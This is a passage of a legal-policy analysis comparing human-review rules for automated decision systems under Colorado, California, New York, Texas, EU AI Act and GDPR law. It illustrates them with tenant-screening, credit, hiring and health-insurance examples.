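A deployer must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the department in July to confirm that this phrase limits only human review, not a person's requests to access or correct data. The statute's structure supports this reading because the phrase appears only in the paragraph on review. The words "to the extent" also suggest that cost can justify a more limited review but not the absence of one. For example, a small landlord might not have to commission a technical audit but might still have to read a court file.

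The August draft lists seven factors that deployers must weigh together, and no single factor is decisive. The table shows how they apply to the tenant with the wrong eviction record.

| Factor | The tenant in Denver |
|---|---|
| Type of review required | Comparing one court file with her application |
| Magnitude of the harm | Loss of her home |
| Reversibility of the outcome | Reversible until the landlord signs a lease with someone else |
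| Value of reviewing the primary evidence | High, because a date of birth could settle the question |
| Deployer's size and capacity | Helps a landlord with one building more than a national company |
| Marginal cost and technical feasibility | Perhaps an hour of work |
| Availability of qualified reviewers | A difficulty for a landlord who works alone |

Size matters here because the Act has no exemption for small organisations, so a small landlord can get relief from the review duty only through these factors.

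The draft requires the deployer to prove with specific evidence that a review is not commercially reasonable. A general complaint about staffing costs would not be enough. If the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that review is reasonable. The deployer can then avoid the review only by proving that it is technically or financially impossible or that it could not change the outcome.

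The presumption's wording is difficult to apply to housing because few refusals are strictly irreversible. A landlord can usually offer the apartment again, at least for a while. In the draft's examples, however, the department applies the presumption to a refused lease renewal without asking whether the landlord could undo it, so refusals of housing seem to qualify in general. Housing is the only basic need the examples mention, but benefits that pay for food would be hard to distinguish from it. It is more doubtful whether a job qualifies, and this affects a great many employers.

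### A refused lease renewal in two versions

The August draft works through the same example of a lease refusal twice. A property management company uses software to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income residents who do not use housing subsidies. The software uses several factors, including rent payments and violations of the rental agreement over the previous two years, and predicts that one resident is unlikely to pay. The company relies on the prediction and does not renew her lease.

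#### Missing evidence

In one version, the resident asks for her data and sees that the record of violations doesn't show that investigations found her not at fault in some of them. She requests a review, explains the omission and sends proof.

The reviewer first considers what kind of review could help. Checking the software would be pointless because it would still have no information about the investigations, so she has to read the resident's proof and decide whether it changes the outcome. She then asks whether this is commercially reasonable. The draft presumes that it is, because the company is denying someone housing. Reading a few documents is not impossible, so the company's only realistic argument is that the proof could not change the result, which would be hard to show before anyone has read it.

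The draft does not require the reviewer to renew the lease. She might find that the remaining violations were serious and confirm the refusal, as long as she gives reasons that address what the resident sent.

#### A system that may have malfunctioned

In the other version, all the data is correct. The resident has no violations and has always paid her rent in full and on time, but the software predicts she will not pay. She asks for a review because she believes the prediction is wrong.

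This reviewer understands how the software is supposed to work and suspects a malfunction, so she decides that it needs an audit. Because housing is at stake, the company would face a particularly high burden in arguing that an audit is not commercially reasonable. If the audit finds a fault, the company can correct the software and run the decision again. If it cannot correct the software effectively, it must review the resident's evidence *de novo*, meaning from the beginning and without deference to the first decision.

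A property management company can seldom audit software it bought without the developer's help. The August draft provides that developers "should" include instructions, as appropriate, for working out the reasoning behind an output, but even with those instructions an audit could take weeks. A manager could read the 24 monthly entries in a resident's two-year rent ledger in a few minutes. If they show that every payment was on time, she has good grounds to renew the lease without knowing what went wrong inside the software. In the example, the ledger comes up only after an attempt to repair the software, but nothing in the definition prevents a reviewer from starting with the ledger, which would usually be cheaper for the company and faster for the resident. The company should still investigate the software afterwards, since a fault that affected one good tenant has probably affected others.

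The example doesn't cover an audit that finds no fault, but another example in the draft suggests what might happen then. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and the software refuses her. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold for the card. The reviewer then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence, because the software "functioned as expected".

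That result is reasonable for a store card with a fixed cut-off, although it is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. The department could argue that no other evidence is relevant once the cut-off has settled the question. The same logic would be harsh in the lease case, where a resident who always paid on time could lose her home because poorly designed software worked exactly as its developer intended. The draft could prevent this, since it calls for a review of the person's own evidence when software considers the wrong factors. But the reviewer has to recognise the problem, and may stop looking after reading an audit report that finds no fault.

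### Objections from business

Business groups object to the rule's timing, its cost and its relation to the statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's main request was for a year's delay. As an alternative, Crenshaw proposed phasing in deployers' duties, starting with the highest-impact ones, such as human review. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, objects to the deadlines for individual reviews and opposes a uniform limit for all sectors and types of decision.

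California's privacy act also gives businesses 45 days to respond to people who ask for their data, so many large companies already have a system for meeting such a deadline. This partly answers NetChoice, although retrieving a customer's data is simpler than reconsidering her loan. Still, 45 days is a long time to read one file, and it may be too long for a tenant who is about to lose her home.

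Crenshaw complains that the department published no quantitative analysis of costs, which makes it hard to judge whether companies can comply in time. According to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication. That is a short period, and the option to request an analysis doesn't excuse the department from knowing what its rules cost. But the cost also depends on how many people request a review. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 card applications and two per cent of those applicants request a review. If each review takes fifteen minutes, as a check like the one in the store card example might, the bank needs fifty hours of staff time.

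CCIA raised a related concern in July, before the first draft appeared. It warned that notices about minor decisions would overstretch staff and turn human review into a formality. It asked for the duty to be limited to decisions with a meaningful and lasting effect. The concern is sensible, since a reviewer with too many cases will start to defer to the software. But the statute already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, and the draft's factors allow a lighter review when the harm is small.

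Crenshaw's broadest objection is that the rule exceeds the statute, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statutory definition also requires primary evidence, information about the output and a reviewer who does not default to that output, and the legislature directed the attorney general to "clarify and implement" the right. Rules on subject knowledge and the content of training fit within that instruction fairly easily. The requirement to suspend the adverse outcome and the ban on software assistance are more open to challenge, because the definition mentions neither. The department could defend the ban as a way to prevent reviewers from defaulting to an output. Suspension is harder to derive from a right to reconsideration, though the department could argue that reconsidering a denied lease is of little use once someone else has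 moved in.

NetChoice makes a narrower version of this argument. It wants the rules to recognise that a reviewer evaluates the decision and its primary evidence and does not have to audit the system's technical output. This would simplify the review in the second lease example, where reading the rent ledger is better anyway. It would make the review in the store card example stricter, because a reviewer who could not rely on an audit would have to look at the applicant's evidence. NetChoice adds that too much human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that good software reduces. This is a real problem when two reviewers treat similar tenants differently, but the objection is less persuasive against a review that people have to request, since the software still decides most cases in the same way as before.

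Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and technology groups at the October hearing also warned of conflicts with existing laws. The statute addresses part of this problem by not requiring a deployer to disclose information that federal law prohibits it from disclosing or that would compromise legally required programmes against fraud or money laundering. A bank may therefore have to leave some of the reviewer's reasons out of its reply to a customer, but it can still conduct the review.

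### Objections from consumer advocates

Consumer groups consider the rules too weak, although EPIC and its allies called the October draft a positive step. In July EPIC had asked the department to require a risk assessment before a company starts to use ADMT. Individual review corrects only one decision at a time, whereas an assessment might have revealed, before anyone lost a lease, that the screening service confuses people who share a name. But the legislature removed the duty to carry out impact assessments when it replaced the Colorado AI Act. If the attorney general restored that duty by rule, business groups would have a much stronger argument that he had exceeded the statute.

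In a comment on the October draft, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, concentrates on what people need to use the right. In Contestability's summary of the comment, *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill imagines a job applicant who learns from the notice only that the employer considered "employment information", which gives her nothing to investigate. If she instead learns that the employer found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can challenge the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

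The August draft already required some of this. Deployers had to give the principal reasons "with specificity", and a reference to internal standards did not count. If a score was among the reasons, the notice had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. Thornhill asks for more, including that companies separate the factors that produced the score from their reasons for acting on it. This distinction also helps reviewers. A landlord may have a correct score but a bad reason for refusing everyone below 600, which a review of the score alone will miss.

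Thornhill also wants protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. The August draft's duty to suspend the outcome "where possible" would provide some, but it lets the landlord judge what is possible. The landlord is also the first to judge whether a review is commercially reasonable. If he decides it isn't and refuses, the tenant cannot sue him under the Act, so he may never have to produce his evidence unless the attorney general asks for it.

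## The definitions in California, New York and health insurance law

California uses its definition of human review to determine whether a business has any duties under its rules on automated decisions. The definition applies earlier than Colorado's review, which begins when someone contests a refusal.

### California's test for human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output and any other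 information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose the tenant with the wrong eviction record lived in Sacramento, and the property manager read her application, references and score before refusing her. For this review to meet California's definition, the manager would have to know what the score predicts and how to use it. Unlike Colorado's definition, California's does not list information about the score's limitations or the data behind it, so the manager might qualify without knowing that the score draws on court records.

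She might also qualify without opening the court file. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of its replies to public comments, a reviewer does not have to examine "all" information. Some commenters asked the agency to replace "relevant" with "necessary", because a reviewer might be unable to look at everything relevant. They also wanted it to be enough that the reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to review each one. The agency kept its wording, so an employer whose recruiter checks one rejection in twenty cannot easily claim that she was involved in the other nineteen.

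Other commenters thought the test was too weak, citing automation bias. They asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources and receive a description of the system's logic from its developer. The agency replied that the duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". That reply would help an investigator who found that a manager had spent ten seconds on each application. But it appears in the rulemaking record, not in the regulation, and it sets no minimum time.

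The agency also declined to say how the test applies to particular tools. When a commenter asked about a fuel delivery company whose software monitors truck drivers and flags some of them for a supervisor, the agency answered that it would depend on the facts. If the supervisor reads the route records and decides for herself whether to suspend a driver, she is probably involved in the decision. If she suspends every driver the software flags, she probably is not, and the software is ADMT.

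An earlier version of the rules would have covered the tool in both cases. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor. One example was a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor. The agency dropped this category in May 2025. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it wanted to focus on riskier uses, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions, but that it might revisit the definition. It estimated that the narrower rules would apply to 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses under the privacy law, and cost them about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $86,000 each.

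Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the revised definition left many Californians unprotected. Other critics told the agency that even a "glancing" human role would now exempt a tool. The agency answered that a business cannot exempt itself by certification, because using ADMT without following the rules breaks the law whatever the business calls its process. That is correct, but businesses still have an incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer.

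### California's appeal exception

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision, California's term for a consequential decision, does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets consumers appeal the decision to a person. The rules for that appeal repeat the elements of human involvement.

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, the appeal reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output that led to the decision, and must have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must analyse that output, any other information relevant to changing the decision, and whatever the person appealing sends in support, and may also consult other sources. The business must explain how to appeal and keep the process easy, with few steps.

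An earlier draft required a "qualified" reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the word, explaining that the rule now lists the relevant qualifications. They are knowledge of the output and authority over the decision, so the reviewer needs no licence, degree or formal training.

Many businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs. If someone opts out before the business has processed her data, the business must make the decision by other means, so it has to maintain a second process for an unknown number of people. If she opts out later, it must stop using the ADMT on her data within 15 business days. The business has to handle an appeal only after it has made a decision and someone disputes it.

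People may find the appeal harder to use than Colorado's review because they learn about it before the decision, while Colorado's notice explaining the right to review comes after a refusal. A California business must describe the appeal in a notice when or before it collects the data it plans to process. The tenant in Sacramento would receive this notice with her application and might not think of it when the refusal arrived weeks later. The agency had proposed a further notice after an adverse decision but removed it to simplify compliance, and Consumer Reports asked the agency to restore it.

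The California exception also does not require the business to give reasons when it rejects an appeal. A person who wants to know how the software reached its output must make a separate access request. In its response, the business must explain the system's logic and how the business used the output. It may also describe the role of any person who took part without meeting the test for human involvement. The exception does not prohibit the reviewer from using other software to help her decide, which Colorado's August draft would have prohibited.

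Because California uses similar elements for both purposes, the tenant could be better off if no person had taken part in the first decision. If software alone refused her, the landlord would have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. On appeal, the reviewer would have to consider her proof that the eviction case names someone else. If the property manager read the file, missed the mistake and refused her, the manager's involvement would satisfy the test, and the ADMT rules would give her no appeal. She could still ask the landlord to correct her data under the general privacy law, but that would not oblige him to reconsider the lease.

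### New York's definition for state agencies

The New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, applied to state agencies. It covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decision-making, so an agency could not avoid the law by adding a person to the process. No agency could use such software to deliver public assistance, or in ways that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Agencies also could not buy such software without that review.

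The act defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control of the decision-making process by one or more people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functionality and were trained to use it. They also had to have the authority to intervene or alter a decision, including the power to approve, deny or modify anything the system recommended or decided.

Most of this definition describes the reviewer. It requires more knowledge of the system than California's does, but it does not require the reviewer to read an applicant's evidence or analyse anything besides the output. For example, if a caseworker overseeing software that calculates child care assistance had the right training and could change any award, her agency could argue that it complied even if she seldom opened a family's file. The word "operational" suggests that the legislature wanted the reviewer to take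 an active part, but the act does not specify how often or in which cases.

The act backed the definition with a form of personal accountability. Before using a system, an agency had to complete an impact assessment signed by at least one person responsible for the human review. The assessment had to test for accuracy, bias and discrimination, and the agency had to repeat it at least every two years and before any change that might alter outcomes. If it found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. Signing the assessment gives a reviewer a reason to learn how the software fails, which a reviewer who only approves individual awards may lack.

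No agency ever had to apply New York's original definition of meaningful human review. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07543* (2023), the act became law on 21 December 2024, and its main provisions were due to take effect a year later. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 14 February 2025. These removed the definition and narrowed the law to tools for employment decisions, such as hiring, pay, discipline and termination. Plural Policy's *S 822* (2025) describes the amended law as covering disclosure of those tools, an inventory of the state's AI systems and protection of employees' collective bargaining rights. The amended law does not require human review when agencies use software to make decisions about a family's child care assistance.

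Part of the old text may have survived. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, an unofficial copy stored in July 2025, still includes the requirement for an impact assessment signed by someone responsible for meaningful human review. This conflicts with the amendment, which removed the definition of "meaningful human review". An agency should check the official code before assuming the duty is gone.

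New York's second law on automated decisions by government agencies was signed on 19 December 2025 and requires transparency and impact assessments, according to BillTrack50 (2025). A follow-up bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, would require local governments, school districts and public universities to disclose their employment tools "to the extent feasible". It would also repeal the article that the December law added. Agencies therefore need to confirm whether the bill passed before they build a process around the December law.

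### Why health insurance law requires a clinician

The general laws seldom help patients when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. California removed insurance from its list of significant decisions, and the Colorado ADMT Act exempts most health plans. Separate statutes govern utilization review, in which an insurer decides whether treatment is medically necessary. Some require a qualified clinician to make or approve any denial on medical grounds, so the patient doesn't have to request a review.

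California had a rule of this kind before it legislated on AI. A California State Assembly analysis describes existing law under which a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, could approve, modify, delay or deny a request. The rule ensures that whoever denies a request has medical knowledge, but does not by itself ensure that they apply it to the patient's file.

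#### Denials signed in bulk

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on bulk denials of claims at the insurer Cigna. Bulk denials show why a licensing requirement is weak on its own. If a licensed doctor signs a batch of denials without opening the files, the insurer can argue that a doctor approved each one, and that it has therefore met a rule that only a doctor may deny a claim. To defeat that argument, a regulator would need a rule on what the doctor must do before signing.

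#### California SB 1120

The California Legislature amended the state's utilization review law to address AI in *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The amendment keeps the older requirement that only a licensed physician, or a licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for medical reasons.

Senator Josh Becker, who sponsored SB 1120, named the bill the Physicians Make Decisions Act. In a California State Senate announcement, the president of the California Medical Association said that AI has a place in health care but should never replace a trained physician's expertise and compassion.

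#### Colorado HB 26-1139

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (HB 26-1139) in 2026, and it applies to actions from 1 January 2027. It covers insurers that use AI for utilization review or hire someone else who does. It also covers pharmacy benefit managers, which handle drug coverage for insurers, and several kinds of organisation that manage care.

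An insurer may use AI to assist with utilization review and to speed up approvals. But if a denial is based even partly on medical necessity, the insurer may not base it "solely on the output" of an AI system. A licensed clinician, licensed physician or other regulated professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues must review and approve the denial. The law also requires a review of what the patient's plan covers.

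An insurer might argue that the word "solely" means no clinician has to approve a denial based on both an AI output and a clerk's note. But the aim stated in the act's opening declaration is to prohibit automated systems from making adverse coverage determinations "without qualified human review", and a clerk is not qualified to review medical necessity.

HB 26-1139 is more specific about what information the software must use than about what the clinician must read. The AI system must base its determination on the patient's medical history, the circumstances the provider describes and other relevant clinical information, as applicable. It may not rely solely on group data. The clinician must "review" the denial, but the act does not list the records to examine. An insurer could claim that a doctor who read only the software's summary had reviewed the denial.

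Colorado compensates for some of this with disclosure. Insurers and the other organisations must tell the relevant state agency in writing:

- which utilization review functions they will use AI for;
- at which points in the process they use it;
- how human oversight works, including the reviewer's qualifications and whether a human must approve an adverse determination;
- how they keep the audit information that shows compliance with the requirements for the AI system.

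Depending on the organisation, the disclosure goes to the Division of Insurance, the Department of Human Services or the Department of Health Care Policy and Financing. The act already requires a human to approve denials made for medical reasons, so the item on whether a human must approve a denial is informative for other denials, such as a refusal because the plan excludes the service.

Regulators can check an insurer's practice against its disclosure. If an insurer reports that cardiologists approve its refusals of heart surgery, an examiner can ask for the names and licences of the people who approved them. The AI system must also produce and retain audit logs, which may help an examiner see what happened in a particular case.

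However, the act does not require insurers to report how many denials each reviewer handles or how long each reviewer spends on them, so an insurer whose doctors sign denials in bulk could truthfully disclose that licensed physicians approve every one. The act also does not require insurers to give this description to patients, so a patient who contests a denial may not know the reviewer's specialty.

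#### Texas SB 815

Texas restricts the software but sets no rules for the reviewer. The Texas Legislature's *Relating to the use of certain automated systems*, or SB 815, forbids utilization review agents to let an automated decision system make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". An adverse determination is a finding that care is experimental or is not medically necessary or appropriate. The ban covers both proposed care and care the patient has already received. It applies to health plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026, with exceptions for administrative support and fraud detection.

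The words "wholly or partly" make this stricter than the Colorado law, but it is uncertain how much software involvement they prohibit. Suppose software recommends a denial, and a doctor reads the file and agrees. The definition of an automated decision system includes software that only suggests or recommends, so a court could find that the system partly made the determination. An earlier version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, prohibited using such software to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial. Legislators removed those words, which suggests that they meant to allow some assistance. To be safe, an insurer can let software approve claims and send the rest to a doctor without a recommendation.

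The earlier version also provided that only an appropriate physician, dentist or other licensed person could make an adverse determination. The enacted text omits this provision, but the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) tells doctors that an appropriately trained and qualified human must make these determinations. SB 815 does not set any qualification, although other parts of Texas insurance law may.

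Texas's insurance commissioner may audit an agent's use of automated systems at any time, which a Texas Legislature bill analysis describes as a way to check compliance with the ban. The act also requires the notice patients receive to describe the screening criteria and identify their source, where previously either was enough. With both, a patient's doctor can look up the criteria and argue on appeal that the patient meets them.

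The Texas and Colorado laws might also treat simple software differently. Suppose an insurer's program denies any claim whose diagnosis and procedure do not match a fixed list. Colorado's requirement applies to an "artificial intelligence system", and the insurer could argue that its program is not one. That argument is weaker in Texas, where an automated decision system can be any algorithm that uses data-based analytics to make, suggest or recommend a determination.

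### Which definitions require a qualified person, a procedure or both

The 2024 New York definition mainly required the reviewer to be qualified, as does SB 1120's rule on who may deny care. Most of the others set requirements for both the reviewer and the reviewer's work, but they differ in how much weight they give each. Texas SB 815 limits what software may do but sets neither kind of requirement, leaving rules about the reviewer to other laws.

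| Law | The reviewer | Her work | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado ADMT Act | Trained, informed about the output and able to change the decision | Considers primary evidence and does not default to the output | Both |
| California, human involvement | Understands the output and can change the decision | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Both, but no credential |
| California, appeal | Understands the output and can change the decision | Does the same analysis and considers the person's evidence | Both, but no credential |
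| New York LOADinG Act, before amendment | Trained, understands the system's risks and can change decisions | Oversees the process, with no set steps | Qualified person |
| California SB 1120, rule on who may deny care | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Decides whether to deny or modify the request | Qualified person |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | Licensed or regulated, and competent in the clinical issues | Reviews and approves the denial; someone must also check the plan's terms | Both, but few set steps |
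| Texas SB 815 | No qualification in the act | No steps in the act | Neither |

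## Building and staffing oversight under the EU AI Act

Health insurance laws mostly specify who may sign a denial. The EU AI Act starts earlier, with the system's design. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can supervise, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to supervise them. For listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, both articles apply from December 2027.

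### What the provider has to build

The first of the five paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Hiring software that rejects applicants overnight and sends the recruiter only a monthly total would probably fail this requirement, because she can't monitor the rejections or stop them as they happen.

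Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. If recruiters predictably treat a ranking as a final decision, the provider cannot defend itself by pointing to a manual that told them not to.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could program the software not to score scanned applications that it cannot read properly, or tell employers to check scanned applications by hand. The built-in measure works even when the employer's staff are busy. Manual checks are cheaper for the provider, but they depend on the staff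 of a company that the provider may know little about.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do.

| The overseer must be able to | A recruiter supervising hiring software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that it reads scanned applications badly, and can see when rejections suddenly rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that she may accept a ranking simply because software produced it |
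| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 70 is a rank, a percentage or a probability |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can interview someone the software ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Can halt a batch of rejections before the emails go out |

The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less than a complex one. The item on automation bias is the least demanding, because it requires only that the recruiter can remain aware of the tendency. She may be aware of it and still approve a bad ranking when she is tired.

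The provider has to work out what a safe state means for its product when someone stops the system. If the recruiter halts the software halfway through sending 77 rejections, some applicants have been rejected and others have heard nothing. For software that sends letters, a safe state may be a queue that holds every message until a person releases it.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that sets a minimum number of reviewers and requires them to check each case before the deployer acts.

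The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two reviewers. This makes the rule cheaper to follow, but it also means that the second reviewer may be checking a nearby colleague's work. The requirement to review "separately" would mean little if the second reviewer could see the first one's answer before giving their own.

The two-person rule for remote biometric identification does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so national legislators could remove much of the rule's practical effect. Article 26 still provides a weaker protection for searches of recorded footage. Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a search, but one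 officer's confirmation could satisfy this requirement.

### Whom the deployer has to assign

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Colorado also requires training and authority, but the EU adds support, which the Act does not define. Support most naturally includes enough time, access to the relevant records and someone to ask when an output makes no sense. On that reading, a recruiter who may overrule the software but has only ninety seconds for each application lacks support.

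The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it runs. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers that use a listed system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people.

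Article 26 lets a deployer decide how to organise its own resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer can therefore assign oversight to one recruiter or ten, using its own staff or a contractor. It cannot leave oversight to the provider, although many employers try to. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published an account of the evidence that deployers typically lack. The first mistake it describes is believing that compliance is the vendor's job. A deployer needs records of how it uses, monitors and logs each system and of how staff escalate problems.

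Article 14 requires that oversight be possible, and Article 26 requires that suitable people carry it out, but neither sets a measure of whether it works. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects five good applicants in a month, and a recruiter with training, working controls and her manager's support catches one. Neither article specifies whether one out of five is acceptable, how many applications she may handle in a day or how often anyone must test her.

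### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26 of the AI Act. Its amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. It does affect oversight indirectly, in three ways.

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission may now limit how Article 14 applies where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and the conditions. The power applies to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it does not cover the deployer's staffing duty in Article 26.

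The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The oversight rules for a factory's AI-controlled press, for example, would therefore be in that regulation.

The third change concerns AI literacy, meaning the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of it. Under the new text, they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training, although some employers may read the new Article 4 as permission to train them less.

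### The draft standard on human oversight

Providers expect a harmonised standard to set out what Article 14 means in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these standards as technical specifications that translate legal requirements. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, if a provider follows it, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

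JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the work and has rearranged it more than once. In February 2026 VDE, a German electrical engineering association, expected oversight to be part of a standard called EN 18229-1 (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). By March the Serbian standards institute, ISS, had registered a separate third part on transparency and human oversight (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft that followed in August covers only oversight.

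That draft is prEN 18229-3. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Its table of contents goes well beyond Article 14. It distinguishes oversight by retrospective review, by intervention after an alert and by continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time, which could matter for AI agents. Another clause sets conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and the next limits the remaining risk. These two clauses could stop a provider from dealing with every problem by adding instructions to the manual.

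The draft also has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". This could narrow the gap in Article 14, because providers would have to produce evidence about how people behave, rather than simply warn them about the bias. But the clause takes up less than a page, while the requirements for biometric identification run to about three. Its effect will depend largely on whether the final version sets a result that the test must reach. Without one, a provider could find that most recruiters follow wrong rankings, record the finding and still sell the software.

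The standard will help deployers less than providers. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An employer that buys hiring software can use the provider's training material, which the draft covers in a separate clause. But following the standard would not create a presumption that the employer has assigned enough competent people.

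#### When it might be ready

The quality management standard, EN 18286, took about a year to go from public enquiry to application. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025 that the enquiry would open within weeks. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the two bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. At the same speed, the oversight standard would be ready in the summer of 2027, leaving only a few months to redesign an interface before the duties begin.

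The October 2025 announcement also described a faster procedure for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, the committee can skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a weakness that commenters found in October 2026 could remain in the first edition.

Outsiders have had difficulty following this work. The German edition of the draft costs at least €105. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency around how standards organisations develop EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is justified, because a technical committee may end up deciding how much oversight a job applicant gets.

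#### Commission guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help companies decide whether a system is high-risk but do not explain how to comply if it is. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a January announcement, promised guidance during 2026 on a broad range of practical issues, but the Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on Article 14 itself.

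The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft to mean that human involvement does not automatically take a system out of the high-risk class. This puts the EU closer to Colorado than to California. Hogan Lovells adds that a general-purpose chatbot may count as high-risk unless its documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. A chatbot marketed to recruiters could therefore be classed as high-risk even if its small print prohibits hiring decisions.

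### The older rule on automated decisions

People who want to contest a particular decision have to rely on rules other than Articles 14 and 26. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that companies planning their oversight can draw on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

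Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

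Like California's test, the word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data and make more than a token gesture. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement.

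#### SCHUFA and the score that decides

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency gave her only a general description and treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the bank had refused the loan.

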